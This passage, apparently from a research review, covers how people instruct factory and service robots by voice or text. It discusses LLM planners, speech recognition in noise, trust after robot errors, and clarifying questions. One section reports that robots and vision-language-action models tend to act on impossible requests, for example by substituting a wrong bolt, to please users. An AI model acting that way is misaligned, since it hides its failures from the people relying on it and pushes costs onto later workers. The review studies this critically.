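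"Build a house" is harder to catch because the model's program only picks and places things, which the robot can do. To catch it, the software would have to detect that the bricks, roof and chimney don't exist, for example by comparing them with the objects the camera has found. The command also doesn't fit the researchers' rule that the test include only tasks the system had the tools to complete.

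The two failures on "back the other way" are the most worrying. The robot had the context it needed, because the system keeps earlier code in the prompt, which let the instructor say "Double the radius" after the arm had drawn a circle. But the model still seems to have interpreted "back" as a direction in the room. The resulting code calls real functions and contains a real distance, so no automatic check on the code would catch the mistake, and the arm would move in a direction the instructor didn't expect.

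Parikka and Pieters attribute most of the other failures to retrieving the wrong information, and two to unexpected output on tasks similar to ones that had succeeded. Their categories account for ten of the eleven failures. Only the two "back" cases are clearly misinterpretations that would have sent the arm the wrong way, so the 22% failure rate overstates how often the language model would make this robot move wrongly. But the test did not cover misheard commands, misidentified objects or slipping grippers.

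### Larger models and unfamiliar parts

The researchers attributed some of the failures to the small, compressed model. In *CoViLLM*, Zhao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in a cell at Pennsylvania State University, using parts from a standard test board made by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They treated the board's gears and pins, which come in several sizes, as parts the robot had never seen. A depth camera locates anything that stands up from the table but doesn't identify it. The operator then names each part and says where it is, such as a connector "in the upper-right". A language model matches these names to the positions found by the camera and writes the order of assembly. Zhao and colleagues describe no speech-recognition step.

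Each model planned nine products: three with two parts, three with three, and three with four. GPT-4.1 mini got six right, the larger GPT-4.1 got eight, and a version of GPT-4.1 mini that the team had trained further on 100 examples got all nine. Mistakes became more common as the number of parts grew. They were caused by errors in command grounding, in which the models put the right steps in the right order but matched some names to the wrong positions.

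The larger model did better, but a little task-specific training helped the small one just as much. Nine plans are too few to rank the models, because even a system that gets all nine right could have a true failure rate of more than 25%. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025, and none of the assembly cells in this section used a leading model from late 2026, so these trials can't show how much of the problem a better model would remove.

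Asking the operator to name the parts is an easy way to build common ground. In the bolt cell, an instructor could say once that the M8 bolts are in the left-hand bin, and the robot would no longer have to guess. But "left-hand" and "upper-right" depend on where the speaker is standing, so the method works only if the operator's description agrees with the camera's view.

### Short replies and wrong tools

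In 2024 the same university had tried a larger model than Tampere's on a different problem, resuming work after an error. Lim, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly in Manufacturing Systems Using Large Language Models*, used Whisper and GPT-4 to control an arm that assembled a four-part product called a cable shark. When the cameras detected overlapping housings, a wrongly fitted wedge or a missing spring, the robot stopped and asked for help. One operator, who knew the assembly, fixed the problem by hand and told the robot to continue.

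The researchers tested operator replies at three levels of specificity. For each problem, they used five phrasings per level and repeated each phrasing three times, for 45 trials per level.

| Operator's reply | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "I've placed the spring component. Please proceed." | 98% |
| Moderately specific | "I've fixed the issue with the spring." | 76% |
| Least specific | "Done." | 36% |

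When the robot asked for a spring, the operator could put one in place and say "Done", which a human partner would take as a short and complete answer. But the operator had to repeat information that the robot already had, even though its cameras could also have detected the spring. Lim and colleagues noticed that replies with words such as "fixed" or "addressed" worked better, probably because the robot's opening prompt described the human's role as correcting errors. They propose letting the robot ask for clarification. Telling the language model more explicitly that it is waiting for an answer might be simpler.

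Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Large Language Model for Natural Language-Based Instruction toward Robust Human-Robot Collaboration*, took roughly that approach to a robot that had picked up the wrong tool. Their robot watched the worker through a camera, predicted the next step and fetched a tool without being told to. The misunderstanding therefore began before the worker had spoken. The repair worked like this:

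1. The worker made a remark such as "Not the flat-head one, the Phillips one."
2. A version of GPT-3.5 that the team had trained further extracted four things from the remark: whether it concerned the task, whether the robot had the right tool, the name of the tool the worker wanted, and any feature such as its colour.
3. Control software compared this with its record of what the gripper was holding and filled in whatever the worker had left out.
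4. The robot returned the wrong tool and fetched the right one.

The third step lets workers make short corrections. If the robot is holding a blue Phillips screwdriver and the worker mentions only the colour red, the system fills in the rest from its record. The two training sets were tiny, with 28 and 41 example commands. The team had started from seven complete instructions and left out the subject, the object or the context (which included the verb), alone or in combination. The larger set gave better accuracy on tools that weren't in the training examples. Gao and colleagues present their accuracy results as bar charts. They describe the test on a real arm as a single sequence and don't say how often it worked. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the division of labour between the language model and the control software is more useful today than the scores.

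### Taking a battery apart

Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues ran far more trials for *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (2026), though with typed requests. Their two arms dismantle electric-vehicle batteries for recycling. Battery designs vary so much between makes and years that reprogramming the arms for each one isn't practical.

A detector first lists the visible parts and their positions as text. The user types a goal, such as removing one battery cell, and a language model with 32 billion parameters returns an ordered list of parts to remove. The model has to add steps the user didn't mention, such as first taking out the screws on top of the cell. To reduce errors, it writes six lists with different random seeds, checks them against a set of rules and picks the first one that passes. An ordinary program then deletes from that list any object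 that doesn't appear word for word in the detector's output.

The team tested 600 requests across 200 real scenes and ran each one three times. A single attempt by the language model produced a completely correct list 76% of the time, compared with 82% for the full system, but the full system increased the average wait from 5.6 to 32.7 seconds. The last filter took about a fifth of a second and added slightly less than one percentage point to the success rate. It would have removed the bricks that the Tampere robot listed but that weren't there. It can't catch the system misreading a request for one battery cell as a request for another, because both cells are present.

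Most of the requests were built around "want" and "remove", a much narrower range of language than an assembly worker would use. Even so, roughly one plan in six was wrong. Erdogan and colleagues don't separate plans that misread the user's goal from plans that got the goal right but the order of removal wrong.

They also had seven people with no experience of controlling robots type two requests each. The participants checked the resulting lists before pressing "Go", and all 14 plans matched what they wanted. A system that was right 82% of the time would get 14 plans in a row right only about 7% of the time. The novices' requests may have been easier than those in the larger test, or some people may have retried before pressing "Go". The participants took 198 seconds on average, compared with 300 for an expert who entered the coordinates by hand, but the researchers offer this comparison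 only as a rough reference point.

### Hearing the command over the noise

Among the trials with a success count, only the cable-shark trial had an operator speaking to the robot, so the results of the others don't include the errors that factory noise adds.

Turcotte and Grondin (2026), in *Lend me an Ear*, tested speech recognition in six kinds of noise, including a drill, a vacuum pump and compressed air. They played speech through a loudspeaker, mixed in the noise at four levels, and transcribed the result with a small version of Whisper. They compared several microphones, including a set of 16 mounted along a robot arm. The arm turns towards the sound, finds the speaker's face with a camera and moves some of its microphones closer.

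| Speech compared with noise | Directional microphone | Fixed square of microphones | Microphones on the moving arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise three times as powerful (−5 dB) | 40.4% | 36.1% | 17.4% |
| Equally powerful (0 dB) | 25.2% | 19.2% | 10.5% |
| Speech three times as powerful (5 dB) | 16.2% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| Speech ten times as powerful (10 dB) | 11.4% | 10.5% | 7.4% |

The percentages are word error rates. If each of the six words in "Put a bolt in tray 1" had an independent 25% chance of being wrong, the recogniser would get the whole command right only 18% of the time. At 10.5%, it would do so 51% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so it would get more commands right than this, and some of the errors would be harmless. But the calculation suggests that a recogniser with a respectable error rate can still make mistakes in a large share of commands.

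Moving the microphones roughly halved the errors in loud noise, but in a factory an arm would swing towards a person's face before the system had interpreted the command. In the worst noise, the system estimated the speaker's direction closely enough only 80% of the time. The test used just four speech recordings and a loudspeaker with a photograph of a face on it, and Turcotte and Grondin plan to repeat it with people.

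Accents alone seem to be a smaller problem than noise. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found average word error rates of about 6% to 11% on accented speech and 7% to 12% on speech with specialist vocabulary, depending on the recogniser. Error rates for spontaneous speech were higher, at 18% to 24%. The accent figures are probably too low, because they include a collection of recordings that three of the four recognisers had trained on. The researchers also found that difficulties add up, so if a worker with a strong accent uses part names beside a running compressor, recognition may be much worse than any single figure suggests. Occasionally a recogniser misidentified the language and produced Arabic or Korean characters.

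Error rates are similar in live use. In *SigmaCollab* (2025), a collection of sessions in which software assisted people with physical tasks, a very small version of Whisper got 20.2% of words wrong.

One remedy is to use a very small vocabulary. In *Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control* (2026), engineers trained a recogniser on "Pick" and "Place" in 40 synthetic voices and tried it on a cobot. It recognised 93% of commands, compared with 87% and 89% for two general-purpose systems. A 7% error rate is still high when there are only two words to tell apart.

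Another approach is to have a language model correct the transcript. *Noise-Robust Speech Transcription with Quantized Language Model* reports F1 scores of about 91% for English and 87% for Italian in heavy noise, on 200 synthetic sentences. F1 combines the share of the right words that the system recovered with the share of its output words that were right. The corrector favours plausible sentences, so it helps when the recogniser has produced nonsense, but it can't help when "tray one" is transcribed as "tray nine", because both are plausible.

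Restricting the vocabulary can also make commands less comfortable to use. Connected Everything's *Investigating spoken dialogue to support manufacturing processes* describes a University of Sheffield project that tried a speech-controlled robot in the laboratory. Direct commands such as "move right arm up" felt awkward, while "back a bit", "towards me" and "pass the spanner" were more user-friendly. However, those commands are vague or depend on where the speaker is standing, and the Tampere system failed on the word "back". The project also recorded a role-played conversation in a very noisy metal-recycling factory and judged two speech recognisers good enough for practical use, but the published summary gives no error rates.

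### Missed commands and stray speech

A robot with an open microphone also picks up sounds that aren't meant for it, such as a conversation at the next bench, a radio or a shout across the hall. De Simone, Greco and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting trade-off in *Context-aware data augmentation for enhanced speech command recognition in industrial environments*. If the software accepts anything that might be a command, it will sometimes act on stray speech, but if it is strict, it will ignore real commands.

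Stray speech is much more common than commands, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the microphone picks up 50 commands and 1,000 stray sentences in a shift. Software that ignores 98% of the stray sentences would still act on 20 of them.

De Simone and colleagues added a detector that switches on the command recogniser only after it detects a keyword. They report high rates for both recognising commands and rejecting noise on recordings from a noisy industrial site. The instructor has to say an extra word each time, and if the detector misses it, the robot does nothing. The instructor then can't tell whether the robot missed the keyword or failed to understand the command. A light or beep that confirms the keyword would show which had happened.

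A system can also use the speaker's position. *Assessing the Value of Multimodal Interfaces* describes a weld inspection workstation that accepted speech only from roughly in front of the microphone and tracked which way the speaker was facing. Thirteen people each read 33 German phrases at the normal working position, and the system recognised 82% of the phrases. The researchers note that these restrictions on position and direction may have lowered the rate. The background noise was 44 decibels, about as loud as a quiet office, and the recogniser was Google's from 2021, so the result is weak evidence of how a modern system would perform beside a press.

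"Stop" is the one command for which a false alarm does much less harm than a miss, so it makes sense to handle it separately. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) does this for an arm on a wheelchair. A small detector on the device listens for "stop" and halts the arm without using the language model. It worked on all 20 attempts, with a typical delay of 210 milliseconds, in which an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 5 centimetres. With only 20 attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in seven. For everything else, a language model interprets the audio directly, and a set of fixed rules accepts the request, rejects it or asks for clarification. The system handled 55 of 60 utterances correctly, including ambiguous ones and speech not meant for the robot.

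Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, go further and remove the transcript. They adapted the robot model π0.5 to turn speech directly into movements, and it responded three times faster than a version with a separate speech recogniser. It remained competitive on the simulated LIBERO tasks and coped well with accents it hadn't heard in training. This approach avoids passing on transcription errors, but it also removes the text that an instructor or technician could read to see which words the robot had recognised. That loss may outweigh the benefits for a factory that needs to trace its mistakes.

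### How much the trials can show

The assembly trials differ in who chose the commands and in what counted as success, so their percentages can't go into a single ranking.

| Trial | Source of the commands | Size | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikka and Pieters | The developers | 50 commands | Correct code | 39 |
| Lim and colleagues | One operator who knew the task | 135 replies | Understanding and carrying out the reply | 94 |
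| Zhao and colleagues | An operator describing the parts | 9 products per model | Correct assembly plan | 6, 8 and 9 |
| Erdogan and colleagues, main test | Requests prepared for the test | 600 requests, three runs each | Correct list of parts, in order | 82% |
| Erdogan and colleagues, novices | Seven people new to robots | 14 requests | Plan matched the person's intention | 14 |

Four of the five results are about plans or code, so a robot could score well and still drop the part. Developers also know which words their system handles well, and may use that knowledge without meaning to. The seven novices are the only instructors in the table who clearly started without that knowledge, and they had just had a training session with two example requests.

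Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim found similar gaps in *Human-in-the-loop and large language models in smart manufacturing*, a 2026 review in the *Journal of Manufacturing Systems*. They covered 180 studies and classified the 76 that had applied a language model or other generative AI in manufacturing. From the production studies, which include work on people and robots sharing tasks, they judge that the software still needs links to live machine data before it can act safely. They also describe most of the design tools as prototypes and find few validated field studies in maintenance. Their search excluded conference papers, where robotics researchers publish much of their work, so they will have missed some cells of the kind described here.

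These trials most need a record of where each failure began. Lim and colleagues attribute their 36% success rate on replies such as "Done" to a lack of detail. But Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found that recognisers are especially prone to inventing words when a recording contains only one, so Whisper may have mistranscribed some of those replies before they reached GPT-4. If so, the operator needed a better microphone, and longer replies would have helped mainly by giving Whisper more speech to work with. Saving the transcript of each reply alongside the robot's action would have been enough to distinguish the two explanations.

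## Experiments on how people instruct robots and what being misunderstood costs them

In most of the assembly-cell trials, the developers or a briefed operator chose the commands, so the results are weak evidence of how other people would phrase them. Experimenters can study this by giving volunteers a goal and recording what they tell a robot to do. They can also measure how hard the volunteers find the work and how much they trust the robot after it fails. The volunteers are mostly students and people recruited online, and the robot's errors rarely have consequences for them.

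### Extra steps and accidental order

People often ask for things indirectly. "Can you pass that tool?", the title of a laboratory study by Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), is literally a question about ability but is meant as a request. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, cite earlier evidence that people give robots indirect commands too, and that they talk to robots more incrementally than to each other, in terms of simple physical actions. Liao and colleagues, for example, found that the essential steps of a task tend to be hidden in a longer sequence that works only in one particular layout.

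These extra steps cause trouble when something moves. In Li and Porfirio's example, a nurse who only wants a patient to have medication tells a hospital robot to get it from the pharmacy, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. On the way to the room, the robot meets the patient in the corridor. A robot that follows every step continues to the empty room, then turns round and comes back.

Distill is a method for getting from the first kind of instruction to the second. It has five phases:

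1. The person describes the task in their own words.
2. The person rebuilds the task as a list of steps, by dragging actions such as "move to" and "grab" onto a timeline.
3. Software removes the steps that the robot could work out for itself. Delivering ibuprofen to a doctor requires picking it up first, so "grab the ibuprofen" goes. The person can put any step back.
4. For each remaining step, the person chooses between that exact action and its result. If all that matters is that the doctor has the ibuprofen, a nurse could deliver it instead.
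5. The person groups the steps that can happen in any order and ranks the groups that can't.

Li and Porfirio first tried language models for the third phase but found them unreliable at guessing which steps a person cared about, so they used a conventional planning algorithm.

They tested the method online with 61 people in the United States. They gave 30 of them a fixed goal: the patient must have ibuprofen and the intensive-care doctor must have the X-ray file. The other 31 made up their own tasks for the same simulated hospital. Planning software worked out the steps a robot would need, and no physical robot was used.

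The fixed goal didn't specify an order, but 77% of the people who received it used words such as "then" or "next", compared with 23% of the people with their own tasks. Some of the first group had a reason for the order. One thought a patient's medicine should come before a doctor's files, for example, but another didn't mind which item the robot collected first because the two places were close together. "Then" can therefore express a requirement or just the order in which the speaker thought of things, and software can't determine which from the word alone.

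The lists contained about twice as many steps as the robot needed. For the fixed goal, the software cut them from an average of 9.5 steps to 4.5, and people's own changes brought that down to 3.9. The benefit was largest when the researchers moved objects around the simulated hospital. In that case, the robot needed 25.1 movements and actions to follow the original lists but 17.8 after the fourth phase, a reduction of 29%. Most of the reduction came from the automatic deletions. For people's own tasks, which were shorter, the reduction was 17%.

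These averages leave out 7 of the 28 people with usable data, whose lists didn't achieve the fixed goal. They had the goal in writing, but five achieved only one of the two results and two achieved neither. Some found the drag-and-drop timeline awkward, which may partly explain the failures. But a robot that followed those lists perfectly would still have failed, and its instructor might well have thought it had misunderstood.

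Removing a step means guessing what the instructor wants. Li and Porfirio take the small change in average length after people's edits as a sign of high agreement with the software, but 40% of the people with their own tasks put back at least one step it had removed, and only 43% left its choices unchanged. In the bolt cell, a planner would treat "go round the back of the fixture" as redundant because any route ends at tray 1, but the instructor may have said it to keep the arm away from a colleague's hands.

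### Workload with and without a language model

When a robot misinterprets a command, the instructor has to notice, stop the robot, work out what went wrong and try again. Few experiments measure the strain of doing this. *Neuroergonomic Signatures of Improved Human–Robot Collaboration in LLM‑Supported Industrial Workflows* (Trapero, Robin and colleagues, 2026) used the most measuring instruments, but it measured something slightly different, the effect of being able to change a robot's program by typing.

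In a Saarbrücken laboratory, 29 volunteers with an average age of 27 fitted coloured button batteries into a housing while a cobot took the finished pieces away. They moved between four stations for ten minutes, with 15 seconds at each. Each volunteer did this under two conditions in random order.

In the conventional condition, the cobot's program covered only two of the four stations, where a screen displayed the colours to copy. At the other two, the volunteers worked out in their heads which batteries added up to a target, and a human assistant collected the pieces. In the language-model condition, the volunteers first typed a request to include all four stations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the new program, and every station then displayed the colours to copy.

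| Measure | Conventional | Language model | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces assembled wrongly | 27.9% | 1.0% | 4.7 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 73.3 | 28.8 | 2.7 |
| Effort (0–100) | 73.3 | 35.4 | 1.7 |
| Frustration (0–100) | 60.5 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 93.2 | 90.1 | 0.26 |
| Blinks per minute | 18.0 | 16.2 | 0.18 |

Trapero and colleagues report averages and standard deviations but no standardised effect sizes, so the last column divides each difference by the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the volunteers varied. All six differences were statistically significant, although the tests were one-sided and could detect only reductions. The effects on errors and ratings are very large, while those on heart rate and blinking are small.

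The very large effects probably come from the arithmetic, which only the conventional condition included. Anyone would make more mistakes and feel more strained doing sums against a 15-second clock. A programmer could have brought the same relief by adding the two missing stations to the old program. The result therefore supports making robots easy to reprogram, but it doesn't show whether talking to a robot is less tiring than programming it another way.

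We learn almost nothing from Trapero and colleagues' experiment about how being misunderstood affects people. The volunteers typed their requests before the timed work started, so the sensor recorded their heart rates only while they sorted batteries. They needed 1.2 attempts on average to get a correct program, so some had to reword their requests, but Trapero and colleagues don't compare those people with the rest. If removing the arithmetic lowered heart rate by only three beats a minute, the effect of rewording one command would be hard to detect that way. Blink rate would be a worse measure, because researchers disagree about what drives it.

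*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) gives a more direct indication of the burden, because its robot really did mishear people. Each of 29 participants solved puzzles alone with a small talking robot in a quiet room. In 5 sessions, speech recognition failed so often that conversation broke down. In the other 24, between a fifth and a quarter of exchanges went wrong because the recogniser returned fragments or nonsense. A typical session had about 33 exchanges in 13 to 15 minutes, so the person ran into roughly seven or eight failures, or one every two minutes.

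All the participants said they were fluent in English, but 16 of the 29 were not native speakers, and the researcher noticed before some sessions that communication was difficult. Many factories also have workers with different first languages. The room at Laurentian University had no presses or compressors.

### Trust after an error

Trust in a robot usually means a willingness to rely on it when the outcome is uncertain. Instructors who trust a robot too little check everything or stop using it, and those who trust it too much stop watching it. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, followed trust through a sequence of successes and failures. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it went to count the remaining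 bricks and reported the number.

The robot first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, as the researchers had scripted, and it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. At each point, the students filled in a 14-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average score before they met the robot was 65.3.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
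| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

One failure removed about 20 points, more than the earlier success had added. After the apology, the score regained 44% of the loss in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. The recovery was mostly in how much the students liked the robot. In the fetching task, they rated it as friendlier and more communicative after the apology than at the start, but their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This seems reasonable, since an apology is not evidence that the robot will do better next time.

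Every student received an apology, so it is unclear how much it helped. Some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the surprise wore off. Success may help more than an apology, since scores after a success were about 75 in both tasks, even though students on their second task had already watched the robot fail in the first.

In the fetching task, the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots trusted the robot even less after the apology. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but operators who never wanted the robot on their line might react the same way.

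The students in this experiment made requests by pressing a button, and the robot failed to carry them out but didn't misinterpret them. An instructor who sees the robot drop a bolt may blame the gripper, whereas one who gets an M6 bolt instead of an M8 may start to doubt whether the robot understands any later command. Naderi and colleagues don't test this difference, which matters in factories because a wrong bolt that looks right can go unnoticed for hours.

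Heron and Lau found that a robot can also gain trust without becoming more accurate. They compared two versions of their puzzle robot. The neutral one answered questions and did little else except check that the person was still there. The responsive one also encouraged people, acknowledged their frustration and offered help before they asked. In the 24 sessions where conversation worked, the responsive version scored 67 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in industrial robots, against 39 for the neutral one. The puzzle scores were 66% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

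Some of this extra trust may have been deserved, since the responsive robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges and the neutral one in 68%. The responsive robot's advantage in trust also fell from about 15 points to 7, with a margin of error that included zero, when Heron and Lau added back the five failed sessions, in which the conversation had broken down. They acknowledge that removing those sessions could have exaggerated the effect, because the robot's manner may have influenced whether a conversation broke down. Still, the experiment suggests that encouragement can make a robot seem more dependable than its results justify. On an assembly line, a pleasant voice could lead instructors to check the tray less often even though it holds just as many wrong bolts.

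### Whom the instructor blames

After a misinterpretation, people can blame the robot or their own wording. Naderi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with simulated construction work, in which workers who blamed themselves for a failure kept more trust in the robot than those who blamed the robot. If that applies to spoken commands, an instructor who thinks "I should have said M8" will go on relying on software that guesses missing details. Blaming the wording may be right if the instructor now states the size every time, but it is wrong if the speech recogniser got a clear command wrong, because better wording won't prevent the next error.

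The construction experiment is closer to industrial work than the student studies, but it is weak evidence about what factory operators would do. One mistake could matter less to an operator than to a student, because an operator who gives a robot hundreds of commands in a shift can judge it against a long record. It could also matter more, because it may scrap a part or stop the line, and a supervisor may ask about it, while a student who receives the wrong number of foam bricks loses nothing.

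Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* that questionnaires given after a session miss changes during it and may not match behaviour. They tracked people pouring chemicals with a robot arm's help, recording signs such as how much they looked at the gripper. From these signs and the arm's own motion, software predicted with 84% accuracy which of two arm movements a person would prefer. The experiment studied the arm's movements, not its errors, but measuring where an instructor looks is still useful because correcting a robot mid-task depends on watching it.

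### What people expect a talking robot to understand

Instructors have to guess what a robot can do, and their guesses affect the instructions they give. Li and Porfirio's participants watched a video introducing an autonomous robot but drew different conclusions about its abilities. One assumed it could "find its own way". Another wondered whether it knew where the rooms were or who the doctor was. A third gave very detailed instructions because people often make mistakes and "I imagine a robot will mess up even more". Factory instructors who make similar guesses might leave out details, such as a bolt size, or dictate every movement.

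Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, tested whether telling people a robot's limits helps. They recruited 120 people, 113 of whom remained in the analysis, to order food from a humanoid robot waiter in a laboratory kitchen in Stockholm. Each person had three conversations with one of three versions:

- The baseline robot apologised when it detected a problem and carried on, as many commercial systems do.
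- The reactive robot explained problems as they arose. If it heard "Mirchi" when it had asked for the number of guests, it reported what it had heard and asked again.
- The proactive robot began by announcing that it would seat the guest and take the order. It warned that it might have trouble understanding, and asked people to repeat themselves if so.

| Measure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
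|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Would use it again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.88 | 3.87 |
| Trust in its performance (out of 7) | 4.59 | 4.74 | 4.83 |
| Words per turn, first conversation | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Words per turn, third conversation | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

In ratings from the first conversation, people enjoyed the proactive robot more than the baseline one and were more willing to use it again. (The test statistic printed for willingness is too small to support the difference in willingness, but the averages and standard deviations do support it.) Ease of use and trust did not differ significantly. In this experiment, there was no sign that the robot lost its users' confidence by admitting its weaknesses.

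How people reacted to trouble is more relevant to a factory. Reimann and colleagues looked closely at the five lowest-rated interactions in each group. When the baseline robot didn't hear them, people seemed confused and waited for it to do something. People with the proactive robot were often visibly frustrated, but they knew what had gone wrong and repeated themselves. Four of the five got the complete order they wanted, compared with two of the five with the baseline robot and all five with the reactive robot.

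The reactive robot could explain only the problems it detected, so it gave no explanation when its microphone picked up nothing. Its group also happened to have more misunderstandings. In a random sample of ten interactions per group, they occurred seven times in the reactive group and three times in the baseline group, which may have lowered the reactive robot's ratings. Some of its explanations were also unhelpful. One guest who had asked the robot to be quick had to clarify the phrase "find 500", which was apparently a speech recognition error.

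People also spoke in longer sentences to the proactive robot. Reimann and colleagues take this as a sign that the guests felt confident enough to talk naturally, which suits a restaurant. At a workbench, longer sentences might be a disadvantage because each extra word could be misrecognised. Telling instructors what the robot can do might therefore work best if it also teaches them what to include in a command. For example, the robot could say "I have M6, M8 and M10 bolts, so please tell me the size" instead of giving a general warning about misunderstandings.

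An operator who uses the same robot every day would soon tire of hearing this explanation. In the restaurant, the few people who described themselves as extremely familiar with social robots rated the proactive version much lower than the others did, which hints at this problem. Giving the explanation only to new users, or after a change to the parts in the cell, would avoid most of the repetition.

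A robot could also tell people how often it fails. In the instructions for *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read that a robot estimates it can pour corn into a pan 8 times out of 10. They also read that it had succeeded at a similar pouring task only 3 times out of 5, and that it had knocked over a milk carton and been unable to pick it up. An instructor given only the estimate would expect too much. The description of the failure is more useful than either number because it suggests what to watch for.

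### A robot that tries and a robot that refuses

People's expectations also affect how they want a robot to handle a command it can't carry out. *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (Horter, Markham, Trigoni and Booth, 2026), a user study cited by Derner, found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses. This is understandable, since even a poor attempt may be partly useful. If a household robot can't find the blue mug and brings a green one, the person can drink from it or send the robot back.

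The same preference could be harmful in the bolt cell. If the robot substitutes an M10 for a missing M12, the instructor sees a bolt in the tray and carries on, whereas a refusal would have delayed the work by only a few seconds. The wrong bolt causes problems later, and they may fall on someone else, such as the next shift, an inspector or a customer. Volunteers who rate the robot immediately after a short session never see those problems, so their ratings will tend to favour a robot that tries over one that refuses.

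Derner also cites evidence that vision-language-action models already tend to act on impossible requests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robot agents hold back when they should, gives examples of better behaviour. When someone asks for "the warm cup" and the camera can't detect temperature, a good reply explains that the robot can't tell from the image which cup is warm. Developers who tune their robots to please users in short trials could strengthen the habit of acting on requests like these.

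A dislike of refusals doesn't have to lead to more guessing, because the robot can also ask. Derner's alternative cost tables illustrate this. One of them doubles the penalty for refusing a clear command, from 4 to 8, and halves the penalty for asking about an infeasible one, from 1 to 0.5. When the only doubt is whether a command is clear or infeasible, the robot's thresholds change as follows:

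| | Original costs | Costlier refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Executes if the probability that the command is clear is above | 67% | 71% |
| Refuses if that probability is below | 25% | 7% |

The robot asks a question when the probability that a command is clear falls between the two thresholds. A heavier penalty for refusing therefore widens the range in which it asks and makes it slightly slower to act. This is a drawback when commands are unsafe, because the robot refuses outright only when that probability is below 22%, instead of 40%. It then asks about more commands that it should refuse, which gives a determined person more chances to insist.

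The wording of a refusal may matter as much as how often the robot refuses. *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) suggests that people may find a robot more trustworthy if its refusal includes something constructive. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot either lifts it anyway, says that it is worried, or explains that it can't lift the crate safely and offers to bring a dolly. Participants rate each response for safety and trust, and for how much blame the robot would deserve if something went wrong. The offer of a dolly still helps the supervisor get the crate moved, without the dangerous lift.

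Sometimes a command both breaks a rule and exceeds what the robot can do, such as an order to carry a crate that is too heavy through a closed-off area. Zhu and Williams, at the Colorado School of Mines, asked people which reasons they would want to hear in such cases and concluded that robots should consistently mention the rule. Mentioning it is also practical, because an instructor who hears only "I can't lift that" may send a lighter crate through the same closed area.

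A robot can also show effort while declining a task. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements that imitate the task as closely as the robot's physical limits allow, so that a watcher can see what it is attempting and why it can't succeed. People who saw these movements thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again. This might partly satisfy the wish for a robot that tries, but it means moving an arm near people only to communicate.

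## Experiments on questions, previews and corrections

A spoken question usually takes less time and effort than a movement that only acts out a task. But it interrupts the instructor, and a badly chosen question does so without resolving the ambiguity. For example, an instructor who believes the cell holds only one kind of bolt will answer "Which bolt?" with "the normal one".

### Choosing the question

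A standard way to choose is to calculate how much doubt each possible question would remove. Researchers measure doubt as entropy, in bits. If a robot has N candidate objects and treats them as equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N, so two candidates give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. The information gain from asking about an attribute a, such as colour, is

IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

where H(C) is the entropy of the candidates before the question and H(C | a) is the average entropy left after the answer. Suppose the bolt cell has these four bins, and the instructor asks for "a bolt":

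| Bin | Thread | Finish | Part number on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M6 | Silver | 4471 |
| 2 | M8 | Silver | 4472 |
| 3 | M8 | Black | 4473 |
| 4 | M10 | Black | 4474 |

The entropy starts at 2 bits. A question about the finish leaves two bins whatever the answer, so 1 bit remains and the gain is 1 bit. A question about the thread leaves one bin if the answer is M6 or M10, and two if it is M8. Half the bins hold M8s, so 0.5 bits remain on average and the gain is 1.5 bits. A question about the part number would identify the bin, for a gain of 2 bits. By this measure the robot should ask for the part number, but an instructor holding a pump cover with both hands probably doesn't know it.

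In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) therefore also require the question to be easy to answer. They showed pictures of everyday objects to 1,200 people recruited online, had them close each picture, and asked them to rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Printed text or colour came first in five of the six categories, and size came last in all six. Their software calculates each attribute's information gain and uses the participants' rankings to break ties.

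The experiment compared three methods of asking questions about requests such as "bring me a drink", using 120 photographed scenes. Online participants answered one question per scene from each method, and a vision-language model then tried to identify the object from the answer. It succeeded 88.5% of the time with the new method's questions, 79.4% when the model wrote its own question freely, and 73.7% when it had to pick a single attribute by itself. Participants also ranked the new method's questions as the easiest to answer.

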